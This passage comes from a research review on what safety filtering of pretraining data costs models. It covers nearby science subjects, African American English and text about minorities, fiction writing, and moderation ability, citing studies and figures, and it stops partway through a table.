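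In models of up to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module removed knowledge of its subject about as effectively as filtering out the subject's text, and Anthropic found no degradation in general performance. However, it measured general performance only by next-token prediction and reported no figures for subjects close to a deleted one, such as immunology after the removal of virology. There is reason to expect losses there, because the general part of the model doesn't change while the model trains on virology text. Whatever that text teaches about cells or the immune system therefore goes into the module and is deleted with it. For a user whose copy lacks the module, knowledge of nearby subjects may be about as weak as it would be after filtering. Unlike with filtering, the developer can give the knowledge back by leaving the module in place. Anthropic describes the results as preliminary,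 has not used the method in any production model, and concedes that some sensitive knowledge may be too entangled with general knowledge for any method to separate.

### Neighbours that nobody has tested

All these measurements use exam questions or the loss on published writing. They leave out much of what scientists and the public would want from a model, including some of the uses closest to what a weapons filter is meant to remove.

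A biologist who asks why a cell culture keeps dying needs practical knowledge from protocols, methods sections and forum posts. A biosecurity filter is likely to remove much of this writing, because vaccine researchers and would-be weapon makers use many of the same techniques. College biology exams hardly test this practical knowledge. Research-level questions run into the floor problem again, because the matched pairs of filtered and unfiltered models are so small that even the unfiltered ones would probably fail.

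Toxicology has been overlooked in a different way. It overlaps with chemical weapons as medicine overlaps with biological weapons. For example, doctors treat both nerve agent and insecticide poisoning with atropine. MMLU has no toxicology subject. Chen and colleagues' filter covered chemical weapons, but they drew their harmless science tests from broader subjects, which might contain a few toxicology questions at most.

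Clinical advice is probably the most important gap, and the medicine experiment suggests how models might fail there. Rathi and Radford chat-trained their largest models and asked them some common health questions, including how adults usually get botulism. This is a food safety question, but a real biosecurity filter would probably target text about botulism because the toxin that causes it is a potential weapon. The unfiltered model correctly named contaminated food. The document-filtered model also mentioned food, but then attributed the illness to salmonella and a fungal toxin. The model trained with loss masking answered that "bullying, peer pressure, and social media can all contribute". Its grammar was perfect, which would make the error harder for a worried user to spot.

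The researchers deliberately filtered medicine out of these models' training data, so the models' answers show the effect on the filtered subject itself. Related subjects would presumably suffer less, but how much less is unknown, partly because of how the researchers defined medicine. They counted psychiatry, public health and pregnancy as non-medical, so the filter should have left them intact. People ask for advice on all three, and all three share much of their vocabulary with the text that the filter removed. The biology tests do not cover them, and neither Rathi and Radford nor *DETER* reports a separate score for any of them.

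## Losses in dialect, informal language and text about minorities

Filters against toxic language can also remove harmless text, because slang, swearing among friends, regional dialect and plain discussion of sexuality or race all share words with abuse. Critics argue that filters remove such text more often than standard prose, that models then predict it less well, and that people who write this way get worse service as a result. Researchers have documented the removal many times. The evidence that models predict this text less well comes mainly from two papers published in 2021, and the evidence about users is mostly indirect.

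Most of this work concerns African American English (which some researchers call African American Language), a variety of English with its own grammar. For example, "be" in "he be driving" marks something he does regularly, and "he at home" leaves out "is". Researchers usually compare it with White-aligned English, the label a widely used dialect classifier gives to text resembling tweets from areas with many White residents.

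### How harmless language comes to count as toxic

Most toxicity classifiers learn from tweets or online comments that annotators have marked as offensive or harmless. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) found that markers of African American English correlated with higher toxicity ratings in several widely used datasets, and that classifiers trained on those datasets learned the same association. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* (Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber, 2019) found systematic racial bias in classifiers trained on each of five sets of labelled tweets.

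*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) traces the link to two causes. Annotators often don't know the dialect and misjudge it. Much real abuse also targets minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear often in comments that annotators rightly call toxic. A classifier trained on such data can learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity, even if every annotator judges perfectly.

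Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021), in *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, tested Perspective API, a widely used tool that estimates the probability that a comment is toxic. Tweets in African American English scored 0.36 on average, compared with 0.26 for tweets in White-aligned English. The tool scored 27.9% of the African American English tweets above 0.5, compared with 15.4% of the White-aligned tweets. The two sets of tweets were not matched for content, so we can't tell from these figures how much of the difference is error.

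A word list can produce the same bias without any annotators. The best-documented case is C4, a web corpus that Google researchers built in 2019 to train their T5 model. They dropped every page that contained any word on a public list of "bad" words, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting them. This filter cannot distinguish a slur from the same word used among friends, or a sex advert from a page about sexual health.

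### What the C4 word list removed

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, rebuilt C4 with and without this step. The list removed 7.6% of documents (30 million of 395 million) but 21% of tokens (42 billion of 198 billion). The removed pages were about three times as long as the rest, averaging roughly 1,400 tokens compared with 430. Like the biology blocklist, the rule catches long pages more often than short ones.

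Much of the removed text was harmless. The team sorted 100,000 of the removed documents into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the documents, were largely sexual, and others covered science, medicine, law and politics. Documents containing words for sexual orientation were more likely to be removed than those containing any other identity terms the team checked. The team read 50 removed documents that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and judged 22% of the "lesbian" documents and 36% of the "gay" ones to be neither offensive nor sexual. Several of these were about same-sex marriage or dating.

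Each document was counted under the variety that the dialect classifier rated most probable. The word list removed 42% of the documents in African American English and 32% of those in Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. In the finished corpus, 0.07% of documents were in African American English. If those documents were of average length and a change to the data raised a model's loss on them by a full nat, the average loss over the corpus would rise by 0.0007 nats, which is too little for a developer to notice.

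Developers noticed the removal rates. *BLOOM* (2022), the report on an open language model, cites the C4 finding when it criticizes building corpora by crawling the web and filtering the result.

### Newer corpora and newer filters

*Data Caricatures* (Deas, Vente et al., 2025) estimated the share of documents in African American English in 12 open pretraining corpora. It ranged from 0.0009% in FineWeb-Edu, which keeps only educational pages, to 0.18% in RedPajama-v2, which is lightly filtered. The share in DCLM-Baseline was about 0.01%. DCLM-Baseline has nearly nine times as many documents as C4, but by this estimate it has only about 350,000 in African American English, compared with about 280,000 in C4.

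They also ran 16 automatic filters over equal numbers of web pages in African American and White-aligned English. Thirteen gave the African American pages lower scores on average, which makes removal more likely. These included the toxicity filter from Dolma, an open corpus, as well as language detectors and several quality filters. Two of the other three used Wikipedia as their model of good writing. Length may explain part of the difference, because the White-aligned pages were about 50% longer and some quality filters favour longer pages. Removal rates also depend on the score threshold a developer sets.

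Deas and colleagues also compared how the 16 filters handled transcribed conversations, tweets and hip hop lyrics. Eleven were more likely to keep the conversations than the tweets or lyrics, and 12 were more likely to keep tweets than lyrics. Lyrics contain more unusual spelling and swearing, which filters react to, than careful transcripts of speech. Keeping transcripts at a higher rate helps less than it might, because they are scarce on the web. The collection in the study contains fewer than a million words.

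Their human checks also reduce confidence in the older figures. Three native speakers with training in linguistics or language technology read 1,054 C4 texts that the dialect classifier had assigned to African American English. They found features of the dialect in 45% of the texts with a classifier probability of 0.5 to 0.6. In texts with a probability of at least 0.9, they found them in only 23%, and many of the rest were lists of search terms or rappers' names. The annotators thought that 51% of the C4 texts with real dialect features were unlikely to come from a native speaker, and most of these did not appear to be written by a human.

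Dodge and colleagues used the same dialect classifier, so their 42% removal rate partly reflects pages that only mention rap artists. The blocklist probably also removes real dialect disproportionately. Automatic detection of 17 grammatical features found that all of them were rarer in the filtered version of C4. Sentences without "is" or "are", such as "he running", were the most common feature before filtering and much less prominent afterwards. But nobody knows the removal rate for text that native speakers wrote.

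Some of the removed text was also worth removing. The annotators judged many of the blocked documents stereotyped or inappropriate for a model to produce. The word list lowered the share of such documents, but about a quarter of the remaining documents were still judged stereotyped, and about a quarter inappropriate. The annotators hardly agreed on these two questions, so the figures are uncertain.

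### Text about women and other groups

A filter can also remove text about a group, whoever wrote it. In *What Are They Filtering Out?*, Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025) identified people named in samples of a 2024 web crawl (about 128,000 mentions per sample), looked up their gender and origin in Wikidata, and counted how many mentions each filter would remove. The table gives the share removed by the five filters aimed at harmful text. "Post-colonial" is the study's term for people from formerly colonised countries and for certain ethnic minorities in the West.

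| Filter | Western women | Western men | Post-colonial women | Post-colonial men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C4 word list | 4.2% | 2.3% | 3.0% | 1.6% |
| HateBase word list | 0.5% | 0.4% | 0.9% | 0.6% |
| Perspective API, threshold 0.8 | 0.13% | 0.11% | 0.11% | 0.11% |
| Dolma toxicity classifier | 0.9% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Profanity-check | 0.89% | 0.21% | 0.52% | 0.22% |

The C4 list, the Dolma classifier and profanity-check removed mentions of women about two to four times as often as mentions of men. Origin had a smaller and less consistent effect, and the C4 list removed mentions of Western people more often than mentions of post-colonial people. Pornographic actor was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters removed, so part of the gap between women and men comes from removals a developer would want. At a threshold of 0.8, Perspective API removed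 almost nothing, and its removal rates were nearly the same for all four combinations of gender and origin. The study covers only people well known enough to be in Wikidata, so its results may not apply to text about ordinary women.

The choice of filter matters because filters for the same purpose flag different sentences. Profanity-check flagged only 35.8% of the sentences that the Dolma classifier flagged. Removing every sentence that either one flagged would discard about 46% more sentences than using the Dolma classifier alone. Maini and colleagues used a similar rule with other classifiers, keeping the more alarming of two scores. Such a rule combines the mistakes of both classifiers.

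Stranisci and Hardmeier also surveyed 55 technical reports and found that developers now disclose less about this kind of filtering than they did a few years ago. The reports for ten models, including GPT-4 and DeepSeek-V3, contain no mention of it, so outsiders cannot tell whether the developers of current commercial models use a word list like C4's.

### Informal writing and English from other countries

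Quality filters remove far more text than toxicity filters do, and they could also penalise casual writing. *AboutMe* (Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues, 2024) tested this by applying ten common quality and language filters, none aimed at toxicity, to 10.3 million websites that describe their creators. The filters generally removed more of the organisations' pages than the individuals', although the researchers had expected organisations to do better because they can afford editors. For example, a widely used set of rules removed 28.3% of organisations' pages and 25.9% of individuals' pages, a difference due largely to the many short product descriptions on company sites. The gap remained for nearly all filters when the researchers compared pages on the same topic.

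This is good news for personal writing, with some exceptions. When each filter removed its lowest-scoring 10% of pages, one trained to prefer pages that Wikipedia cites removed 21% of the pages in a blog-like group. Another, trained on Wikipedia itself, removed about a fifth of the pages by people who called themselves "mama" or "momma". Pages linked to less prestigious occupations also scored slightly lower.

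The clearest disadvantage was geographic. CLD2, a language detector meant to keep only English pages, was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page associated with Eastern Asia as one associated with Northern Europe. Some of these pages mixed English with another language, and others were in English but full of names the detector didn't recognise. C4 used a different detector and kept only pages it rated at least 99% likely to be English. Language filtering like this can make a model worse at the English used in Singapore or Lagos before any safety filter runs.

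### Do models then predict such text less well?

Dodge and colleagues wrote that removing this text would make models perform poorly on text from and about minorities, but they did not train a model to check. Xu and colleagues came closer to testing this. They used comments rated by annotators to make GPT-2 medium, an existing OpenAI model, less toxic in four ways. Only one of these, fine-tuning on non-toxic comments, changed the model through its training data. The other three were steering the model's internal processing as it wrote, blending its predictions with those of a second model trained on non-toxic text, and generating ten continuations and keeping the least toxic.

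They then measured perplexity on non-toxic tweets in both dialects and on 1,000 non-toxic tweets that mentioned a minority identity. Steering multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on White-aligned tweets and by 4.3 on the identity tweets, equivalent to raising loss by 0.7 and 1.5 nats. As the researchers increased the strength of blending, the ratio of perplexity on African American English to perplexity on White-aligned English rose from about 3 to almost 400.

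These numbers are weak evidence about pretraining because they come from methods that act while the model writes. Of the four methods, fine-tuning is the most similar to a late stage of training on filtered data, and it also increased perplexity more on the dialect and identity tweets than on non-toxic White-aligned ones. Crowdworkers rated the other three methods as less fluent than the original model, but not fine-tuning. Part of the damage also came from training on comments and testing on tweets.

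In the more relevant experiment, Welbl and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, then trained others on versions of C4 without the documents that had a Perspective score above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. These versions kept 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents, respectively. All the models trained for the same number of steps, so a shorter run cannot explain any loss.

The researchers tested the filtered and unfiltered models on tweets in African American English and White-aligned English, and on Wikipedia sentences about people of different genders and ethnic groups. Filtering raised the loss on all of these texts, but more on African American English than on White-aligned English. The unfiltered model predicted sentences about actresses and actors almost equally well, with losses of 3.414 and 3.412, but after filtering it predicted the sentences about actresses less well than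 those about actors. Text about Hispanic Americans had the lowest loss of any ethnic group before filtering and the largest increase after it. Filtering can therefore create gaps between groups as well as widen existing ones.

Much of this loss was visible in general tests. With the strictest filter, accuracy on LAMBADA fell from 50.1% to 34.9%, and the model did about as well on C4 overall as an unfiltered one a third of its size. With the mildest filter, which is closer to what a developer might accept, LAMBADA accuracy fell by 1.6 points and the loss on the least toxic documents rose by only 0.03 nats. Human readers rated text that the models wrote from ordinary web prompts, and found the filtered models' text about as grammatical, comprehensible and consistent as the original model's.

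Even the mildest threshold, 0.2, was much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that Welbl and colleagues consider advisable for content moderation. The average tweet in either dialect scored above 0.2, so the filter would probably have removed a document that read like an ordinary tweet. Only 0.6% of C4 documents scored 0.5 or more, so a filter set there might have affected dialect much less, but Welbl and colleagues did not train a model at that threshold.

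The original model was also a weak baseline because it trained on C4 after the word list had removed many of the dialect documents. Its loss was already 5.53 on African American tweets and 4.77 on White-aligned ones, which correspond to perplexities of about 250 and 120. The experiment therefore measured the effect of a second filter, and the effect of the first remains unknown.

The same problem affects the more recent studies of safety filtering. O'Brien and colleagues trained on about 410 million documents from DCLM. If those documents were typical of DCLM, the classifier would label only about 45,000 of them as African American English, and many of those would be search terms and song titles. Their unfiltered model may already have been so weak on the dialect that a further filter could hardly make it worse.

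### When the loss itself understates the damage

Welbl and colleagues add a warning about using loss to measure this kind of harm. Suppose that a developer puts a filter on a model's output. The model gives a text x of n tokens the probability p(x), and the filter accepts it with probability c(x), which is never below some small value ε. The system keeps generating until the filter accepts a text, so it produces x with probability

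p(x) · c(x) / Z

where Z is the average acceptance rate. Since Z is at most 1 and c(x) is at least ε, this probability is at least ε · p(x). The loss per token can therefore rise by at most

(1/n) · ln(1/ε)

A filter could reject 99 of every 100 texts about actresses and raise the loss on 100-token texts by at most 0.046 nats, although the system would hardly ever write about actresses. In an experiment with a filter that picked the best of several outputs, the loss rose by between 0.09 and 0.13 nats for every group. These similar increases look like fair treatment but prove very little. The result covers output filters, but Welbl and colleagues think similar concerns apply to filtered training data. A small gap in loss between groups is therefore only weak evidence that a filter is unbiased, though a large gap is good evidence of bias.

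Toxicity scores can also overstate how toxic a filtered model's output is. As filtering became stricter, the text that Perspective API still flagged was increasingly about minorities. The word "gay" appeared in 4.1% of the original model's flagged outputs and in 30.2% of those from the most strictly filtered model. One of the researchers read 50 such outputs and found only 34% clearly toxic. A developer who kept filtering until the score stopped falling could therefore remove many mentions of gay people that aren't clearly toxic.

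Both experiments date from 2021 and used models that are very small by today's standards. Deas and colleagues, and Stranisci and Hardmeier, studied corpora and did not train models. No study from 2025 or 2026 appears to have trained matched models with and without a toxicity filter and compared their loss by dialect, though a technical report could contain such a result that has gone unnoticed. Larger models might need fewer examples to learn a dialect, or they might learn the standard language so well that the gap widens.

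### Are users served worse?

The most direct evidence comes from a study in which Xu and colleagues gave detoxified models the first half of 50 tweets in each dialect and asked crowdworkers to compare the continuations with those of the original GPT-2. The detoxified models did worse on dialect prompts in topic, fluency and style, and all of them tended to change the subject. But completing a tweet is very different from helping someone, and three of the four detoxification methods would not affect a model trained on filtered data.

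Deas and colleagues cite studies in which Black users found that language technology lacked cultural knowledge and suspected that developers had overlooked people like them. These studies show dissatisfaction but do not trace it to filtering. It could as easily come from the small amount of dialect on the web, the choice of benchmarks or the later training that turns a model into an assistant.

Another study they cite found that African American users preferred chatbots that replied in mainstream English. If so, users may lose little when a model cannot write the dialect, but they could lose a lot when it misreads what they write. Someone who tells a health assistant "my chest be hurting" means that the pain keeps coming back, whereas "my chest hurting" usually means that it hurts now. A model that treats the two as the same could give the wrong advice. Users can avoid this by switching to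 standard English, but Xu and colleagues regard having to switch as a harm in itself. Testing understanding would be more useful here than measuring perplexity, because a model can assign a phrase a low probability and still interpret it correctly.

### Possible remedies

Better annotation would help at the first stage. When Sap and colleagues told annotators that a tweet was probably in African American English, the annotators became significantly less likely to call it offensive. Giving annotators this information costs little compared with training a model, and developers could do it for the datasets they use to build filters. It would not correct a word list or stop a classifier from linking identity words to abuse when the training comments that contain those words really are abusive. Native speakers also don't always agree on what a model should produce, as the annotators in the corpus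 study showed.

A developer could also set a different threshold for each dialect, so that the filter wrongly removes the same share of harmless text from each. A single threshold seems unfair because, at 0.5, Perspective API would flag nearly twice as many African American tweets as White-aligned ones. Separate thresholds, however, require the developer to identify the dialect of each page, and the usual classifier mislabels most of the web pages it classifies with the highest confidence. A single higher threshold avoids that difficulty but lets more abuse through. Testing the filter on dialect before use is worthwhile but may not be enough. Dolma's developers did this, and Deas and colleagues still found that its toxicity filter favoured White-aligned English.

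Developers can also choose the sources instead of filtering whatever a crawl returns. For BLOOM, organisers held events where language researchers listed websites to include. Deas and colleagues recommend involving speakers of the dialect in such choices, partly because collecting more of their writing without consent would create privacy risks.

The most important reply to this concern is that later training might repair the loss, but it is also the reply with the least evidence. A model that knows standard English well already has most of what it needs to learn a related dialect, so a modest amount of good text in midtraining might recover much of the loss. Rathi and Radford's finding that filtering has most of its effect early in training also suggests that later repair is possible. But good dialect text is scarce, and ordinary post-training data probably contains little of it. Nobody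 seems to have published an experiment that filters out a dialect, trains the model further and measures how much of the ability returns.

Developers may be able to avoid repair by leaving more of the text in. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025) tested this with an extreme source, mixing posts from the forum 4chan into C4. Adding more toxic text made the base model more toxic, but up to a point it also made the model easier to steer, and the steered models were less toxic than before. If that holds for ordinary slang and swearing, a developer could keep dialect in pretraining and deal with abuse afterwards. The experiment used 4chan posts, so it does not show what models would gain in dialect.

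## Losses in fiction and other creative writing

There is almost no direct evidence on whether safety-shaped pretraining makes models worse at writing fiction. A direct test would train two models identically, except that sexual, violent or abusive material is filtered out of one model's data, and then ask readers which model writes better stories. No published study appears to have done this, though one may exist. There are good reasons to expect a loss, and a few experiments have measured something close to it.

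### What the filters take from fiction

Perspective API scores text for profanity, insults, threats and attacks on identity, and novelists use all of these. Villains threaten people, soldiers swear, and a comic novel about a funeral may joke about the corpse. *AI-generated stories favour stability over change* (2025), a study of stories by OpenAI's GPT-4o mini, points out that one common definition of toxic language includes flirtation and anything sexual, threatening or insulting, without which a novel "would be rather dull". Slang in dialogue adds to the risk of a high toxicity score, as it does for writing in dialect.

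In *A Pretrainer's Guide to Training Data*, Longpre, Yauney and colleagues (2023) scored the sources of the Pile for toxicity and quality. Books had the most profane, toxic and sexual text of any source, but ranked close to Wikipedia for quality. Developers therefore can't assume that toxic text in books is mostly bad writing. The Pile probably understates the overlap between toxicity and quality, because its makers left out some sources as too toxic or explicit.

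The stories people request also overlap with the content that filters flag. *The Garden of Forking Prompts* (2026) extracted 275,635 story prompts from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Automatic classifiers marked 67.9% of them as toxic and 43.5% as explicit, compared with 33.7% and 8.5% of WildChat's longer English prompts overall. These figures are weak evidence about published fiction, because people who write to a chatbot may want explicit stories more often than readers of novels do, and one user can submit many versions of a prompt.

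Document filters are especially likely to remove novels because novels are long. Suppose a violence filter removes a whole document if it flags a single passage, as O'Brien and colleagues' classifier does, and splits a novel into 200 passages, each with a 1% chance of being flagged. If those chances were independent, the filter would keep the novel with probability 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%. In practice, flagged passages would cluster in certain books, so the filter would keep mild novels more often than this and violent ones less often.

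The loss may also be modest. Classifiers react mainly to wording, so a country-house murder told in polite prose would probably pass the filter, and a model could learn much about plot and menace from such books. Developers may also want a model that is bad at pornography. The unintended losses would be in horror, crime, war fiction and satire, where harsh language serves the story.

### What LAMBADA and book questions can register

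LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage from a novel, is a weak test of fiction writing. Its passages were chosen so that the wider context leads readers to expect the last word, but good stories often depend on words that readers don't expect.

Ngo, Raterink and colleagues (2021), in *Mitigating harm in language models with conditional-likelihood filtration*, used LAMBADA to test models trained with and without filters for harmful text. One filter was a blocklist of explicit words and slurs, and the other used a language model. For the second filter, they wrote short hateful statements, such as one calling Black people inferior, and measured how likely the model was to continue a document's opening with each one. They removed the documents that made a statement most likely. Eleven of their co-workers read a sample of the documents marked for removal and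 judged 9.4% harmful and 83% harmless.

In models with 355 million parameters, LAMBADA accuracy was 68.0% without filtering, 62.2% with the blocklist alone and 67.5% with both filters. The second filter ran on text that had already passed the blocklist, so the model with both filters had less text to learn from than the blocklist-only model, yet it scored more than 5 points higher. Ngo and colleagues concluded that the second filter had left a better corpus. An unlucky training run for the blocklist-only model is at least as plausible. Four more models, each trained with the blocklist and a single hateful statement, scored between 67.1% and 69.1%, so the blocklist alone is very unlikely to have caused a 6-point drop.

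The blocklist looks more harmful in a smaller pair of models. At 128 million parameters, the unfiltered model scored 49.0% and the blocklist-filtered one 46.2%. Ngo and colleagues suspected that the benchmark contained offensive text, so they dropped the test passages with blocklisted words. The gap only narrowed from 2.8 points to 2.7. If the gap is real, the filtered model was worse at ordinary narrative, even in passages with no blocked words. The blocklist may have caused this by removing whole stories because of a few words.

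Longpre and colleagues tested the extreme case by removing books altogether. They trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on the Pile, leaving out one kind of source each time, then fine-tuned each model to answer questions and tested it on 27 question sets. The table gives some of the changes relative to a model trained on the full Pile.

| Source removed | Share of data removed | Average of all questions | Common-sense questions | Questions from books |
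|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 7% | −2.7 | −6.5 | +1.0 |
| OpenWeb (pages that Reddit users linked to) | 7% | −1.4 | −5.8 | +0.1 |
| Common Crawl (general web pages) | 27% | −4.8 | −8.0 | −2.9 |
| Academic writing | 13% | +0.2 | −1.1 | +0.3 |

Books contributed more to the average score than any other source of similar size. Surprisingly, the last column shows that a model trained without books did slightly better on questions drawn from books. Each row comes from one training run, so a change of 1.0 may be noise. Even so, if scores on those questions don't fall when all books are removed from the training data, the test is unlikely to show what a filter does to fiction.

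Quality filters affected results on the same question sets more than toxicity filters did. When Longpre and colleagues removed the 24% of C4 with the highest toxicity scores, the score on book questions fell by 0.9, while the average fell by 2.0. A quality filter that removed only 9% of C4 lowered the book score by 2.2 while raising the average by 2.5, and stricter settings lowered the book score by up to 6.7. This filter was meant to favour text resembling Wikipedia and books. If a model writes poor fiction, the safety filter may therefore not be the cause.

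Developers also have a safety reason to use fewer books. Removing them lowered the measure of toxic output by about 6%, more than removing any other single source. Someone who checked only toxicity scores and book questions would conclude that leaving out the novels did no harm.

### How generated text could narrow style

Safety-shaped pretraining may also affect fiction through the text it adds. Maini and colleagues had a model rewrite harmful pages in an explanatory tone, and Tice and colleagues added generated stories about well-behaved AI systems. *Generative Data Refinement* (2025) also has a language model rewrite toxic text while preserving its meaning, and reports that the resulting data are diverse. Such rewriting suits facts better than fiction. If a model rephrases a villain's threat politely, the reader still learns what the villain wants but no longer has a reason to fear him.

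A small amount of generated text can make up a large share of a corpus's fiction. Suppose that fiction makes up 2% of a corpus, and that a developer uses one model to generate additional documents equal to 1% of the corpus, a third of them stories. About one seventh of the fiction would then come from that model and share its habits of plot and phrasing.

Perplexity would be nearly useless for detecting the result. Let q(x) be the probability that a model trained only on human fiction gives to a passage x, and let m be the generated share of the fiction. A model that learned the mixture perfectly would give the passage a probability of at least (1 − m) · q(x). As with Welbl and colleagues' output filters, this limits the rise in loss per token, here on a human passage of n tokens, to at most

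(1/n) · ln( 1 / (1 − m) )

If nine tenths of the fiction in the training data were generated, a perfect learner's loss on a 500-token passage by a human author would rise by less than 0.005 nats per token. The rise would probably be larger for a real model, because it learns imperfectly and the generated text may also displace human fiction. But without an opening to imitate, even the perfect learner would write like the generator nine times out of ten, so the sameness would show up much more clearly in a batch of the model's own stories than in the loss.

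Few studies of detoxified models check whether their outputs have become more alike. *Detoxification for LLM* (2026) did so after training GPT2-XL, an older OpenAI model, to be less toxic. The model's outputs became shorter and were sometimes empty, but the paper concluded from a keyword search for stock phrases that the model had not fallen back on a few typical outputs, a failure called mode collapse. A keyword search can miss stories that share a plot but differ in wording, and the model was not asked to write stories.

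### Adding books to increase variety

Solati Dehkordi and Lampos (2026), in *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation*, measured variety in a way that would suit a test of filters. They took the base versions of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, small open models from Meta and Google, and continued pretraining them on 18 million tokens from 150 books. The books came from Project Gutenberg, a library of mostly old books, and BookCorpus, a collection of novels. To turn each model back into an assistant, they added 60% of the difference in parameters between its ordinary instruction-tuned version and its base version. Finally, they used reinforcement learning to reward varied stories that met a minimum standard.

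Each model wrote ten stories for each of 100 prompts. Another language model labelled every story with one of nine genres, one of three tones (humorous, somber or neutral) and one of three styles (descriptive, action-focused or heavy on dialogue). Coverage is the average share of the possible labels that appear among the ten stories. Cosine distance measures how much the stories differ in meaning. It is 0.297 for stories that people wrote for the same prompts. The table gives the results for Llama.

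| Measure | Ordinary assistant | After the books | After the books and reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genre coverage | 21% | 27% | 38% |
| Tone coverage | 60% | 72% | 83% |
| Style coverage | 54% | 68% | 80% |
| Cosine distance | 0.125 | 0.174 | 0.226 |
| Stories with a proper ending | 73% | 11% | 99% |

On average, the ordinary assistant used fewer than two of the nine genres in ten attempts at a prompt. Training on books widened the range, but at that stage the model seldom finished a story. Gemma showed the same pattern, with smaller gains.

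Solati Dehkordi and Lampos's main comparisons do not show whether pretraining on more fiction makes a model's stories more varied. The model trained on books also received only 60% of the instruction tuning, and they found that variety fell as they added more tuning. They attribute the low variety of current models largely to post-training, which pushes a model towards typical, highly rated answers. If they are right, post-training may reduce variety so much that readers would hardly notice an earlier loss from filtering.

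Solati Dehkordi and Lampos also ran an automatic toxicity screen over BookCorpus, but not over the Gutenberg books, and dropped every passage of 500 to 800 tokens that scored too high for explicit, obscene or toxic content. This is less drastic than dropping whole novels. They write that the screen did not constrain the corpus's creative or stylistic diversity, but they report no comparison with an unscreened version. Even with that comparison, their measures might have missed a loss, because a story can be classified as horror without being frightening.

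### Image models

A study of image generators comes closer to the missing experiment. In *No Safe Dose*, Friedrich, Helff and colleagues (2026) trained the same model on about 8 million images with and without the 1.2% that a classifier had marked as unsafe, and found no systematic loss of quality. FID, which compares the statistics of generated and real images (lower is better), was 27.9 without the filter and 28.1 with it. The prompts for this test were captions of everyday photographs, so a model that had lost the ability to paint a battlefield would have scored about the same. The choice of metric matters, because a model trained on only 100,000 images had a better FID on the everyday captions (26.5) than the full-sized model but did worse on a second measure, which used prompts meant to elicit unsafe content. Its images were roughly twice as far from the reference images, which Friedrich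 and colleagues read as reduced variety. On this more sensitive measure, the filtered model did slightly better than the unfiltered one (33.1 against 36.4). This is evidence that removing a small amount of unsafe material need not reduce variety. However, the training images were mostly the output of other image models, and no person judged whether a dark scene worked.

### Measures that would settle the matter

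Base models follow instructions poorly, so the simplest approach is to give a filtered model and its matched unfiltered model the same opening from an unpublished story and ask readers which continuation they would rather keep reading. The readers should not know which model wrote which continuation. Half of the openings should call for cruelty, fear, desire or black comedy. If the filtered model loses only on these openings, the filter has probably removed something those scenes need. With 400 independent comparisons, the standard error of the preference rate is 2.5 points, enough to detect a 57% preference but not a 52% one. Readers who dislike gore may prefer the filtered model's tamer scenes, so the test needs people who read this kind of fiction.

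Researchers need many stories per prompt to measure variety, as in the study by Solati Dehkordi and Lampos, and they need to measure quality too. One rival method in that study produced stories with the largest cosine distance, 0.236, but finished fewer than 2% of them. Three human readers gave its sets of stories 2.95 out of 5 for diversity, compared with 3.87 for the study's own method. Automatic labels are good enough for genre, since the labelling model's choice matched people's on 83% of stories and people agreed with one another on 81%. Labels for whether a threat is credible or a joke is dark would need the same check before anyone relied on them.

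The easiest measure is loss on novels published after the developer collected the training data, so that neither model has seen them. Researchers could sort the novels by genre, run the filter over each one, and compare the filtered and unfiltered models separately on flagged and unflagged passages. If the filtered model's loss were higher only on flagged passages, it would have lost the explicit material and little else. If its loss were higher on unflagged passages of horror or war novels, but not of children's books, the filter would have weakened the model on those genres as a whole. The same test would work for filters unrelated to sex or violence, using plague novels for O'Brien and colleagues' biology filter and stories about murderous robots for Tice and colleagues' filter on discussion of AI.

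## Losses in recognising harmful text for moderation and red-teaming

A model trained on little abusive text may be worse at recognising real threats as well as at writing threatening scenes. People increasingly rely on models to recognise harmful text. Moderators on a social platform may use a model to sort comments into harmful and harmless, so that a person need only read the doubtful ones. Red-teamers, who test an AI system before release by acting as hostile users, can use a model to draft realistic test requests and grade the answers.

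The argument that filtering damages moderation and red-teaming is that both need a model that recognises harmful text, models learn to recognise it from examples, and filters remove the examples.

Safety researchers also need models that can recognise harmful text. Rathi and Radford used a Claude model to judge which of their models' answers were refusals. Maini and colleagues trained a safety classifier on 10,000 examples that GPT-4 had labelled. A developer who filters the training data for one generation of models will therefore want a model that still has this ability to build the next filter. The ability includes not flagging harmless text. When Maini and colleagues tried Llama 3.1 8B as a judge, it gave a student's post about motorised sunglasses a harm score of 4 out of 5, citing self-harm and radiation.

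The other two premises are weaker. A model can learn what abuse is from news reports, court judgments and people's complaints about it, without reading much of the abuse. Developers can also supply examples later. Maini and colleagues trained their classifier on 30,000 mostly clean web pages, 3,000 posts from 4chan, 3,000 toxic statements from a research dataset and 3,000 toxic comments. The argument therefore depends on whether a filtered model that gets such examples afterwards can recognise harmful text as well as an unfiltered one.

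### Detection scores after toxicity filtering

Longpre and colleagues tested this in 2023 by training 1.5-billion-parameter models on versions of C4 without the documents that Perspective API scored above some threshold. They then fine-tuned each model on labelled examples from a detection task and tested it on new ones. The Social Bias Frames task is to spot offensive posts. ToxiGen consists of machine-generated statements about 13 groups of people, and much of its hate is implicit. The researchers also used the third and fourth rounds of DynaHate, a series of adversarial datasets designed to be hard for classifiers.

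Higher scores in the table are better. The "average change" column gives the mean proportional change across the four tasks, and the last column gives the mean proportional change across three measures of how much toxic text the model writes.

| Filter applied to C4 | Data kept | Social Bias Frames | ToxiGen | DynaHate round 3 | DynaHate round 4 | Average change | Change in toxic output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
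| None | 100% | 91.2 | 91.1 | 89.0 | 84.2 | 0 | 0 |
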